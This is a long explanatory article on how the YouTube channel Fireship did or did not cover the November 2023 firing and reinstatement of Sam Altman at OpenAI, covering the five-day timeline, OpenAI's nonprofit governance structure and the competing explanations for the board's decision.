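# Fireship's coverage of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

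## What is Fireship, and what happened at OpenAI in November 2023?

Fireship is a YouTube channel for programmers. Jeff Delaney, a US-based developer, founded it in 2017 and publishes short coding tutorials and quick, sardonic videos about technology news. In November 2023 the biggest news in his field was a fight for control of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November. The company then went through two interim chief executives, and nearly all of its staff threatened to leave. By the early hours of Wednesday 22 November, US Eastern time, the board had agreed to take Altman back.

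### The channel

According to Patterson in *Fireship.io*, notes on an early podcast interview, Delaney was using Angular (Google's framework for web applications) and Firebase (Google's ready-made back end for apps) for client work when he noticed how little material covered the two together and began making tutorials about them. He later changed the name from Angular Firebase to Fireship so that he could cover more topics. Even then, at around 275,000 subscribers, some viewers loved the pace of his videos and others found it rushed.

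Delaney explained his method in a video made when the channel had just over 400,000 subscribers, transcribed in GoTranscript's *How I Built a Successful YouTube Channel with Programming Tutorials*. He assumes that most of his viewers are intermediate developers, so he skips the basics and tries to present the content as efficiently as possible. He doesn't write a script. He records the narration first, almost sentence by sentence, and then adds pictures that each stay on screen for one to five seconds. He never shows his face. He puts the most effort into the visuals of the first minute, because YouTube promotes videos that people keep watching.

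That video is about tutorials, and parts of its method don't work well for news. Delaney starts a tutorial by building the project himself, so he knows exactly how the code works before he explains it. Nobody outside OpenAI could have such direct knowledge of a boardroom dispute. He also recommends sleeping on a finished video and watching it again with fresh eyes. That is good advice for a lesson on databases, but a news video could be out of date by morning if OpenAI named a new chief executive overnight.

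The Code Report is the news side of the channel. Delaney launched it on 1 February 2022 with an episode about a student who tracked Elon Musk's private jet using Python, and he promised breaking news that every programmer should know, as Engineer's Codex's *How Fireship became YouTube's favorite programmer* recounts. The channel's tutorials and explainers, such as a two-minute introduction to the C language, can collect views for years. A news video gets most of its audience at once, so it helps to publish while people are still searching for the story. The jokes and the speed are much the same in both kinds of video.

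vidIQ's *Fireship*, a page of channel statistics from 6 August 2025, gives an average length of four minutes over 749 videos. The average covers tutorials as well as news and dates from almost two years after the crisis, so it is only a rough guide to a Code Report of 2023. Still, four minutes of brisk speech is perhaps 700 or 800 words, jokes included, about the length of a single newspaper article.

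Fireship had a large audience for such a specialised subject in late 2023. Engineer's Codex, writing some time after December 2023, put the channel at over 3 million subscribers, though the figure during the crisis was probably a little lower. December 2023 was its best month up to that point, with over 20 million views and more than 150,000 new subscribers. The previous March, when OpenAI announced its GPT-4 model, the channel had 16.9 million views. The December record came the month after Altman's return, so it doesn't show how many people came for the OpenAI story. CreatorDB's *Fireship* counted 4.24 million subscribers on 25 July 2026, with about two uploads a week. Electrify, a media company that invests in YouTube channels, lists undated figures of 4.3 million subscribers and 760 million lifetime views on its website. Electrify bought into the channel in 2024, after the crisis, and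 has been strengthening the team since then, according to Electrify's *Our creators*.

### The five days

Two terms recur in almost all writing about the crisis. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that is about as capable as people at most mental work. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems, including future ones that people might be unable to control, from causing serious harm.

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and in 2023 a nonprofit's board oversaw the whole business. Its six members were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

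Brockman posted a timeline of Altman's firing the day it happened, Friday 17 November, and Data Center Dynamics reproduced it. According to Brockman, Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday night to ask for a talk at noon on Friday. Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him that he was being fired and that the news would go public very soon. Sutskever texted Brockman at 12:19 pm Pacific time, and in a second call a few minutes later Brockman learned that he was losing his board seat but keeping his job. Brockman also wrote that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the only manager who had known since Thursday. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, got one minute's warning, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI*, a compilation from the following Monday.

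OpenAI (2023) explained only that, after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board in doing its job. Murati became interim chief executive. The announcement gave no example of what Altman had hidden or misstated, and it used the word "safety" only to describe Murati's responsibilities. In *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI declined to answer questions about the alleged lack of candour. Brockman quit within hours. Three researchers also left, including the head of a team that evaluated potential risks from AI.

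So on Friday night the public had an accusation without details and an angry account from one of the two men who had lost their board seats. Analysts were guessing at the cause, and Rowan Curran of the research firm Forrester told O'Brien that the problem seemed to be the individual, not the technology or the business.

**Saturday 18 November.** Staff heard two different explanations for the firing. At an all-hands meeting, which Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* dates to the day after the firing, Sutskever suggested that the board had acted to make sure OpenAI builds AGI that benefits everyone. Some employees took him to mean that Altman had been pushing the technology too fast. Later that day the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote in a memo to staff that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security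 practices. He called it a "breakdown in communication". The memo's text appeared in Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023).

Lightcap's memo sounds more authoritative than it was. He was not a director, he wrote that the announcement had surprised everyone, and he was relaying what the board had told managers in conversation. Two days later, he was the second person to sign a letter demanding that the directors resign. On the night of the settlement, Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) included a recap that attributed the memo's "malfeasance" denial to the board itself.

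By evening, coverage had shifted from why Altman had left to whether he would return. Fortune (2023) cited a report in The Verge that the board had agreed in principle to resign and reinstate him, then wavered and let a 5 pm Pacific deadline pass. Forbes reported that investors were planning a pressure campaign. These accounts of private talks all came from anonymous sources, and the board confirmed none of them.

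On Sunday 19 November, Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate and posted a photograph of his visitor's badge. That afternoon, Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported in *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* that the two sides were deadlocked over his role and the make-up of the board. Semafor's *Former Twitch Chief Executive Emmett Shear to become interim CEO at OpenAI* (2023) reported that people close to the talks still had hope at 5 pm Pacific time, but the negotiations collapsed that evening over who would sit on a new board. For the moment, anyone who had told an audience on Saturday night that Altman was on his way back looked wrong.

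The board replaced Murati, who had been planning to rehire Altman and Brockman, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Sutskever told staff the news, according to *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023), which cited The Information. Shear had publicly warned about the dangers of AI, and Semafor noted that this aligned him with some of the directors. His appointment made it easy to see the whole affair as a dispute about safety. To counter that impression, Shear wrote in his first statement that he had checked the reasoning behind Altman's removal before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.

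**Monday 20 November** was the busiest day, so what a journalist or YouTuber reported depended a good deal on when they stopped reading the news. Just before 3 am Eastern time, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023), on Microsoft's own site, is dated 19 November because it was still Sunday on the West Coast, where the company has its headquarters. At 8:15 am Eastern, Sutskever reversed himself, writing "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions" and promising to do all he could to reunite the company. Fortune (2023) noted that until then people had believed he was the ringleader.

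The employees' letter came out the same morning. The signers told the board that it lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI and had never produced written evidence for its allegations, despite many requests. They also wrote that the directors had told management that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". That quotation is the employees' account of a private exchange. The signers said they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that there were jobs for all, unless the directors appointed two new lead independent directors, reinstated Altman and Brockman, and then all resigned. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the full text. Sutskever signed the letter, although he was one of the directors it asked to resign.

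The number of signatures rose quickly. thezvi recorded 505 out of 770 employees, about two thirds. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported more than 700 by Monday afternoon, including Murati's. By the end of the day the total was 747 of 770, or 97 per cent, according to people with direct knowledge cited in a Financial Times report that ran in The Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). A video that gave the figure as "about 500" was therefore accurate that morning but badly out of date by evening.

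Monday's press had started to settle on an explanation for Altman's firing, although the board had added nothing in public to its case. OPB's *Ousted OpenAI leader Sam Altman joins Microsoft* (2023) described an apparent rift between AI safety and the push to release powerful new tools. Fortune repeated a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit public harm. Lightcap's memo and Shear's statement, both public by then, were evidence against that explanation.

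The dispute remained unresolved for most of **Tuesday 21 November**. The directors were holding out and were ready to test whether staff would really leave, and venture investors were looking into legal action, according to The Irish Times. An internal memo from late Monday described "intense discussions" and more talks planned for the morning. Nadella said he would back Altman whether he worked at OpenAI or at Microsoft. Rival AI companies, including Anthropic and Cohere, were seeing more interest from businesses that used OpenAI, which was probably the development that affected working developers most directly. Anyone publishing that afternoon had to describe Altman as heading to Microsoft but possibly returning to OpenAI.

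At around 10 pm Pacific time on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Sam Altman's return. Some accounts date the deal to 22 November because it was already that day in time zones further east.

**Wednesday 22 November.** The terms were a lopsided compromise. Altman got his job back, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman of a new initial board. He was joined by Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, who kept his seat after having voted to fire Altman. Brockman returned to the company and Shear left. The Day's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board members* reported, citing sources, that Altman would have no board seat, that the three directors would choose a larger board of up to nine, and that an independent investigation would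 examine the events, including Altman's part in them.

The old board left without giving specific reasons for firing Altman, as O'Brien (2023) pointed out that morning in *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*. Altman and Taylor gave a few more terms in later messages to staff. Murati became chief technology officer again, and Microsoft, which had learned of the firing a minute before the public, gained a non-voting observer on the board. The investigation took longer to start. On 8 December, Taylor named the lawyers from the firm WilmerHale who would run it.

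## What did Fireship publish, and how did it explain the board's power?

Searches of channel lists and transcript collections have found no Fireship video about the OpenAI crisis, and no transcript or dated description of one. Delaney may well have made one, since the story was big and close to his usual subjects. Until a recording or transcript turns up, it would be unfair to judge how well he explained the board's power.

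### What the lists contain

The social-media tracker LunarCrush lists no Fireship uploads between 8 September 2023, when Delaney tried out Bun (a tool for running JavaScript), and 18 December, when he showed how to run an uncensored language model from the French company Mistral. This gap is weak evidence that he never covered the crisis, because the list seems to omit many videos. At around two uploads a week, he would have released well over twenty in that period. The list also ranks videos by recent engagement, and people probably return to a Linux tutorial far more often than to a news bulletin from 2023.

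A dataset of Fireship transcripts on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, is a more promising source. The transcripts date from 4 February 2024, eleven weeks after the firing, so they could include an episode from November 2023. The ten videos in the public preview are mostly programming lessons, and none is about OpenAI. One is a Code Report on Google's developer conference. Delaney opens that episode by giving the date, 11 May 2023. If he opened a crisis episode the same way, its transcript would show how far events had progressed when he made it.

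transcript.lol's *Fireship Transcript on Youtube* has only four transcripts, all requested by users. The one called "The Gemini Lie" is probably from December 2023, because Google launched its Gemini model on the sixth of that month. Its title points to Google, and nothing ties it to the dispute at OpenAI.

Regular viewers had already come across Altman. In May 2023 Delaney covered Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency that checks people's identity by scanning their irises, and named Altman as a co-founder. He wrote in the video's description that some people called Worldcoin a dystopian scam, while others believed it would make the global economy more equitable.

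### How four people could fire Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed the head of the company that Friday without consulting its investors. A month earlier, OpenAI had been in talks to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, triple the figure of six months before, according to Defector's *What The Shit Is Happening With OpenAI And Sam Altman*. Those shares would not have given buyers a vote on who ran OpenAI.

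OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Developing AGI was going to take billions of dollars, as The Conversation's *Who is Sam Altman, OpenAI's wunderkind ex-CEO* explains, and Altman raised the money by adding a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Know Your Meme's *Firing of Sam Altman from OpenAI* reproduces the company's announcement of the firing, in which OpenAI described this 2019 restructuring as a way to raise capital while preserving the nonprofit's mission, governance and oversight. By 2023 there were four layers, which OpenAI set out on its website:

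1. OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit, a charity incorporated in Delaware. The six directors sat here.
2. OpenAI GP LLC, a management company that the nonprofit owned outright and used to control everything below.
3. A holding company, in which the nonprofit, employees and investors had stakes.
4. OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company. The holding company owned most of it and Microsoft owned a minority.

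Investors put money into the companies in the bottom two layers, which the nonprofit at the top controlled. Stakes in those companies carried a right to share in the profits but not to elect the nonprofit's directors. Microsoft had reportedly committed $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, so a large investor can threaten to replace a board that dismisses a popular chief executive. Founders often protect themselves further with shares that carry extra votes. Altman held no equity in OpenAI directly, and even a large stake wouldn't have protected him, because it would have been in the for-profit subsidiary and not the charity that controlled it. The charity had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. Defector calls the board "handpicked", which would make the firing more surprising, but handpicked directors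 are still free to vote against the person who chose them.

OpenAI's capped-profit company limited what an investor could earn to a multiple of the original stake, and any profit above the limit went to the nonprofit. With a cap of 100 times, someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. The cap was the best-known oddity of OpenAI's structure, but it had almost nothing to do with the firing.

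The Conversation oversimplifies by applying the 100-fold limit to investors in general, including Microsoft. When OpenAI announced the structure in 2019, it set the limit at 100 times for first-round investors and said it expected lower multiples for later rounds. The difference is large for Microsoft, because 100 times $13 billion is $1.3 trillion, which would hardly have been a limit at all. But the cap only determined who would get the money if OpenAI became enormously profitable, so an explainer for programmers could leave it out without misleading anyone about how Altman lost his job.

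**The directors' duty** matters much more. Directors of a normal business are expected to protect the company's value for its shareholders. OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, and the company's website named humanity, rather than investors, as the nonprofit's principal beneficiary. The investors' agreement advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". An investor who lost a lot of money because of the firing would therefore have struggled to argue that the board had broken a promise to protect it.

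The board's unusual power over Microsoft came from the same duty. The board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. In principle, the charity's six board members could deny Microsoft, one of the world's largest companies, access to what might be OpenAI's most valuable technology.

When people called the firing a coup, Sutskever said he could understand the word but disagreed with it. "This was the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit," he said, as quoted by thezvi. He was right on the narrow legal point, since hiring and firing the chief executive is a normal part of a board's job. The board didn't have to prove misconduct either. In its statement, O'Brien reported, the board said it "no longer has confidence" in Altman's ability to lead.

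The extent of the duty is less clear. In theory, a charity's directors could defend even destroying the company, a possibility raised in the employees' letter, if they thought it had become a danger to the people it was meant to benefit. But they also had to exercise reasonable care, and there was a serious argument against letting the company fail. If OpenAI collapsed, its researchers would probably continue the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would oversee them. The nonprofit would then have lost its main means of pursuing its mission, with very little gain in safety.

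According to Read, a newsletter writer, four of the six directors voted to fire Altman: Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. He says the firing took place over Google Meet on Friday afternoon. A later account, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, says the board voted on Thursday 16 November. Both accounts could be right if the directors decided on Thursday and told Altman on Friday, which would also explain how Murati knew a day early.

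Firing Altman took four of the board's six votes, the smallest possible majority. The three outside directors could not have done it alone, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could have tied a full-board vote at three to three. The three insiders could also have blocked a vote by staying away from the meeting, since Delaware's default rules, which a company's bylaws can change, require four of six directors to be present to do business. The firing therefore depended on Sutskever's support, and he changed his mind on Monday.

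The board had also shrunk during 2023, from nine members to six, after three outsiders left: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former congressman. Nobody can know how they would have voted, but on a board of nine, the four members who voted to remove Altman would have needed at least one of them for a majority.

thezvi also points out that a charity of this type usually needs a majority of independent directors, meaning people who don't work for it. OpenAI's board had three employees and three outsiders, so it didn't meet that test. OpenAI relied instead on a majority of directors having no financial stake, which it could reach by counting Altman, who had no equity. After Altman and Brockman left the board, three of the four remaining directors were outsiders, and OpenAI could call the board mostly independent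 by either test.

The legal structure explains how the board could fire Altman. The directors legally controlled the companies, but they could not force employees to stay or Microsoft to keep supporting the new management. Investors had no vote, but their bargaining power turned out to be enough to bring Altman back.

### What happened to nonprofit control

The November 2023 settlement replaced most of the directors but did not change OpenAI's structure. Investors gained little formal power. According to a headline in the online bibliography kept by Gwern, an independent writer, OpenAI was not expected to offer Microsoft or other investors seats on the new board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, and Microsoft gave up its observer seat that July.

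OpenAI proposed a bigger change in December 2024, when it published a plan to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have received shares and used its wealth for charitable work, but it would no longer have controlled the business. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital and that investors wanted conventional shares. Critics, including Musk and some former employees, objected that the nonprofit existed to control AGI and that no amount of shares could make up for losing that control.

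The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it was based, had a say because they oversee charities in their states. After discussions with both offices, OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, as under the 2019 arrangement. The company would still become a public benefit corporation, and ordinary shares would replace the capped returns that were also part of that arrangement.

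Fireship took up this decision in a video called "Google Must Be Cooking Up Something Big...", which is mainly about the programming ability of Google's Gemini 2.5 model. Delaney also promises to "analyze the recent move by OpenAI to remain controlled by a non-profit", according to the description on thereflex.nl, a site that lists the channel's 2025 videos. The list is undated, but this video comes immediately after one on the programming library React that LunarCrush dates to 5 May 2025, so Delaney probably published it within days of OpenAI's announcement.

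The description is right on the main point, since the nonprofit was keeping control that it already had. But OpenAI was also ending its profit cap, which readers would have missed if they took the description to mean that nothing was changing. The description contains no opinion on the decision and doesn't mention the 2023 firing. It shows that Delaney thought the nonprofit's role was worth some of a programmer's time, though he put it second to a new coding model.

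Other Fireship videos about OpenAI focused on the people involved. In January 2025 Delaney covered Stargate, OpenAI's plan for huge new data centres, in a video whose title described an intensifying "beef" between Musk and Altman. The description linked to an earlier video labelled "Elon vs Sam Altman". The title emphasised the personal feud, though Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was largely about whether the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission.

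OpenAI completed the reorganisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and held about 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation's stake was worth around $130 billion at the time, and it also received a warrant for more shares if the company's value grew enough. Microsoft negotiated a change to the old AGI clause so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. LunarCrush lists Fireship videos from the next two days about a household robot and the code editor Cursor, and neither description mentions the reorganisation.

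The Foundation holds only about a quarter of the shares, but its power comes from a separate right to appoint all the company's directors and replace them at any time. A safety committee on the Foundation's board can also stop the release of a model. Under these terms, a majority of the Foundation's directors could still have OpenAI's chief executive removed, by replacing the company's board if necessary. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the reorganisation took effect, so replacing that board would have meant largely replacing themselves.

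## Why was Altman fired, according to Fireship and according to later evidence?

The board fired Altman mainly because four directors had stopped believing what he told them. They said roughly this at the time, but so vaguely that almost nobody was satisfied, and most of the later evidence supports it. In November 2023, six other explanations were also circulating: a fight between safety and commerce, a secret breakthrough called Q*, a warning letter from researchers, Altman's side ventures, a director's competing product, and a Microsoft takeover.

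Without a Fireship video from that month, it is impossible to say which of the seven explanations Delaney asserted, joked about, dismissed or ignored. The closest substitute is an episode of The Code Report (2024) from 7 December 2024, about OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. Delaney treats the dispute over that plan as a matter of money and rivalry. Musk gave the nonprofit more than $44 million and believes OpenAI has defrauded him, while Altman, according to Delaney, has been trying to use government regulation to crush competitors.

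Delaney says in the episode that Altman would get 7 per cent of OpenAI, worth about $11 billion, but labels this a "current rumor". The label was a good choice, because OpenAI's chairman had already said that the board had discussed no specific figure, and Altman received no shares in the 2025 reorganisation. Delaney mentions neither the 2023 firing nor AI safety. But he made the episode a year after the crisis, about a different dispute, so it is poor evidence of how he explained the firing.

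### Q* and the two letters

Reuters reported on Wednesday 22 November, after the deal for Altman's return, that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. A video made earlier in the week could not have included this. Hetzner (2023) repeated the report in Fortune the next morning as a possible factor in the firing, in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*.

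The discovery was Q*, pronounced Q-star, a model that could reportedly do maths at the level of a schoolchild. This mattered because the chatbots of 2023 worked by predicting plausible text and often got sums wrong, so a program that reliably found the right answer might be starting to reason. Some programmers guessed that the name combined Q-learning, a way for software to learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, with A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path between two points. Altman had told a conference the day before he was fired that he had recently been in the room for a major advance, which added to the excitement.

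Reuters relied on two anonymous sources, had not seen the letter, and described the letter as one grievance on a longer list. According to Tech Newsday's *Is OpenAI’s Q* Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), sources soon told The Verge that the board knew of no such letter and that progress on Q* had played no part in the firing. Some people had taken a message from Murati to staff as confirmation, but an OpenAI spokeswoman said that Murati had only told staff what the media were reporting. Ten days after the firing, Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* also reported that the board had never received a letter about Q*.

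The denials are more believable than the original story, although The Verge's and Platformer's sources were also anonymous and may have been the same people. The directors were under attack for giving no reason, and a letter about a danger to humanity would have been a better defence than anything they offered, so they had little motive to pretend it didn't exist.

Q* was a real project. Altman called the report an "unfortunate leak" a week later, and in July 2024 Reuters traced the project to work that OpenAI later released as its o1 model. Delaney reviewed o1 in the December 2024 episode without mentioning Q*. He said that it scored very well on maths and coding tests but felt similar to other models, and that its most expensive mode had "almost correctly" built an app for him. The rumour concerned an important line of research, but there is no good evidence that the research led to Altman's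 firing.

People sometimes confuse the Reuters letter with another one that appeared briefly on GitHub during the crisis. In it, anonymous writers, supposedly OpenAI staff, accused Altman and Brockman of "deceit and manipulation" in their pursuit of AGI. Musk shared it and commented that the concerns seemed worth investigating. Platformer reported that this letter had few specifics and that the board never received it either. The directors did get a long written warning that autumn, but it came from Sutskever and was about Altman's conduct.

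### Side ventures, Poe and Microsoft

Bloomberg reported during the first weekend that Altman had been seeking billions of dollars from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds for a new company to make AI chips. He had also approached Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment firm SoftBank, about a hardware device to be designed with Jony Ive, formerly of Apple. Sutskever and his allies reportedly objected to Altman's use of OpenAI's name in these efforts. Developers were hearing about the chip venture at the time, since the notes to *CR 545*, an episode of a Jupiter Broadcasting programming podcast, list it as a topic.

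The chip plan probably irritated the board but didn't cause the firing. A better-documented complaint is about the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund that invested in young AI companies. Board members were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned it, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Altman said he didn't benefit from it, and OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and transferred control in 2024. If those statements are right, the fund is weak evidence of greed. It better supports the directors' complaint that they kept finding out important things late.

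The theory about Adam D'Angelo spread mostly as speculation on X. His company, Quora, ran Poe, a chatbot app on which people could build their own bots. On 6 November, eleven days before the firing, OpenAI announced customised versions of ChatGPT that did much the same thing. D'Angelo therefore had a conflict of interest when he voted to remove Altman, who had launched the competing product.

But D'Angelo needed three other votes, and none of those directors had a stake in Poe. The best evidence in his favour comes from Altman, who had reason to resent him. In a message to staff on 29 November, Altman wrote that D'Angelo had always been clear about the possible conflict, had stepped out of decisions when appropriate and had offered to leave the board. Altman may have been trying to stay on good terms with a director he still had to work with, but no later evidence contradicts him.

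Some forum users guessed on Monday 20 November that Microsoft had been planning to hire Altman for some time and that the board had found out. The timing doesn't fit that theory. The firing surprised Microsoft, its share price fell that Friday, and its chief executive then spent days trying to get Altman reinstated. Microsoft did come close to acquiring most of OpenAI's staff without buying the company, but its offer of jobs explains the board's defeat much better than it explains why the board fired Altman.

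### Loss of trust

The board accused Altman in its announcement of not being candid. Two days later, the directors told staff in a memo that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. The New York Times obtained the memo, and Let's Play Index's *Why did OpenAI fire Sam Altman?*, a catalogue page for a small YouTube channel's explainer, quotes the paper's coverage. A video maker working early that week could therefore have found a somewhat fuller version of the board's case, but it still included no examples.

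The first examples came from a Business Insider report, which Lawler passed on while updating The Verge's live page. It said Sutskever had given employees two explanations. One was that Altman had assigned the same project to two people, and the other was that he had given two board members different opinions of the same employee. Such things happen in most offices and would hardly justify removing a chief executive on their own.

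A fight over who sat on the board was more serious. In October 2023 Helen Toner had co-written a research paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with the caution of its rival Anthropic. Altman complained to her that the paper had damaged OpenAI. In *November 2023 Gwern.net newsletter with links on TODO*, Gwern (2023) collected reports that Altman then tried to remove a director and win a majority, and that executives had told Sutskever the real reason was to make OpenAI more independent of effective altruism, not the paper. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes the dangers of AI very seriously.

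Altman's opponents on the board risked losing their majority if Toner left. Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley could still have outvoted Altman and Brockman three to two, but if Altman had then filled the empty seat with an ally, the board would have split three to three and could not have removed him. The directors had been unable to agree on any new members that year, Platformer reported, and once they had a majority against Altman they hurried to act before he could stop them. They had no explanation ready largely because they acted so quickly.

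Toner gave her first long account in May 2024, in a podcast interview that Hetzner (2024) covered for Fortune. She accused Altman of repeated dishonesty, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that he had given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, and that he had lied to other directors to get her off the board. She also said that two executives had described psychological abuse and supplied screenshots. By the end, she said, the four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

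Some of the details can in principle be checked, which makes them more useful than general complaints about character. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Murati also doubted his leadership, and she, Toner and Sutskever began keeping records of what he did.

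Sutskever described those records under oath in October 2025, when Musk's lawyers questioned him for the lawsuit Musk v. Altman. At the outside directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email because he thought Altman would make the discussions vanish if he learned of them. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the dossier was about 70 pages long. The page counts may differ because Sutskever also wrote a memo about Brockman.

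The testimony weakened the board's case in places. Most of Sutskever's screenshots came from Murati, and he had not checked some of the stories with the people involved. He said that he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge and that an inexperienced board had rushed the process. He also had a personal grievance, because Altman had reduced his role in October 2023. The memo could still be accurate. Murati was a senior executive who saw Altman at work every day, and her complaints and Toner's concerned different incidents. But the four directors often relied on the same few witnesses, so their agreement counts for less than four independent judgements would.

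Altman has disputed much of this. He said in 2024 that he very significantly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. His defenders on the new board, Taylor and Summers, argued that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model already available for months, which would make his failure to tell the directors about it less remarkable. They also said they had found him "highly forthcoming" over six months of almost daily contact. In March 2024 Altman did apologise for how he had treated a former director who he believed was harming OpenAI, saying he should have shown "more grace and care". In a podcast interview in December 2023, he had said that he was still a little in shock but had learned important lessons at a "painful cost" (Mollman, 2023).

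The law firm WilmerHale had the best access to both sides, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published on 8 March 2024, the firm attributed the firing to a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between Altman and the old board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also faulted the board for moving fast, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

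Altman's supporters were too generous in treating this as an acquittal. A board can have the right to fire someone without being obliged to, and the summary doesn't say whether Altman lied. The public has only OpenAI's account of the review. According to The New Yorker, the company never released a written report, although many employees and executives had expected one.

On 18 May 2026, the jury in Musk v. Altman found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had been honest with his directors in 2023. Sutskever's testimony in the lawsuit is more useful than the verdict for understanding the firing.

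### Safety against commerce

The most popular explanation was also one of the first. On Friday night the technology journalist Kara Swisher posted that, according to her sources, the company's profit-making direction under Altman and its speed of development had clashed with its more cautious nonprofit side. *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?*, on Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, carried her posts that weekend, including her description of the firing as a "badly managed coup de Sam". Tech.co's *Why Was Sam Altman Fired?* repeated her account as possibly the real reason behind the board's complaint about Altman's candour.

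The Atlantic then published a long article by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel on years of tension inside OpenAI. Altman had written to staff in 2019 about the company's different "tribes". In *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, Willison told his readers, many of them developers, that the article strongly supported the theory of a split over speed and commercialisation. Programmers who believed this theory on Monday had good reporting to support it.

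A fair amount of evidence supports this explanation. Toner had criticised the ChatGPT release in print. Sutskever had told staff that the firing was about making sure AGI benefits everyone. After removing Altman, the directors approached Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about running OpenAI and merging the two companies, according to a report in The Information that Lawler relayed. Amodei had left OpenAI to found a company with more emphasis on safety, so the approach suggests that some directors wanted the same emphasis at OpenAI.

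But according to the same report, the board also offered the job to Nat Friedman, who had run GitHub, and Alex Wang, who ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Both were commercial technology executives, so the offers would be odd if the board wanted above all to slow down. That explanation doesn't account for Murati's actions very well either. She ran much of OpenAI's product work, supplied most of the evidence against Altman, and then supported his return.

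The timing also makes it less likely that the pace of releases was enough to get Altman fired. The directors kept him for almost a year after ChatGPT came out and for eight months after GPT-4. Shear denied that a specific safety dispute had caused the firing, and he had no obvious reason to hide one, since he worried about AI himself. WilmerHale's lawyers, who had far more documents, reached a similar conclusion.

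These denials are narrower than they sound. Suppose all four directors thought the three additions to GPT-4 were harmless, and so had no disagreement with Altman about safety. If he misreported what the safety committee had decided, they would still have had a serious problem, because they could not tell next time whether a dangerous product had passed its checks. Their complaint would be about honesty, but it would matter mostly because of safety.

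The outside directors had other jobs and depended heavily on what the chief executive told them. In an essay listed in Gwern's bibliography, someone who tested GPT-4 before its release reports finding that the board had not even tried the model and was unaware of its jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The directors deserve some of the blame because they could have asked for access. But part-time overseers can't test everything and need to be able to trust the person who reports to them.

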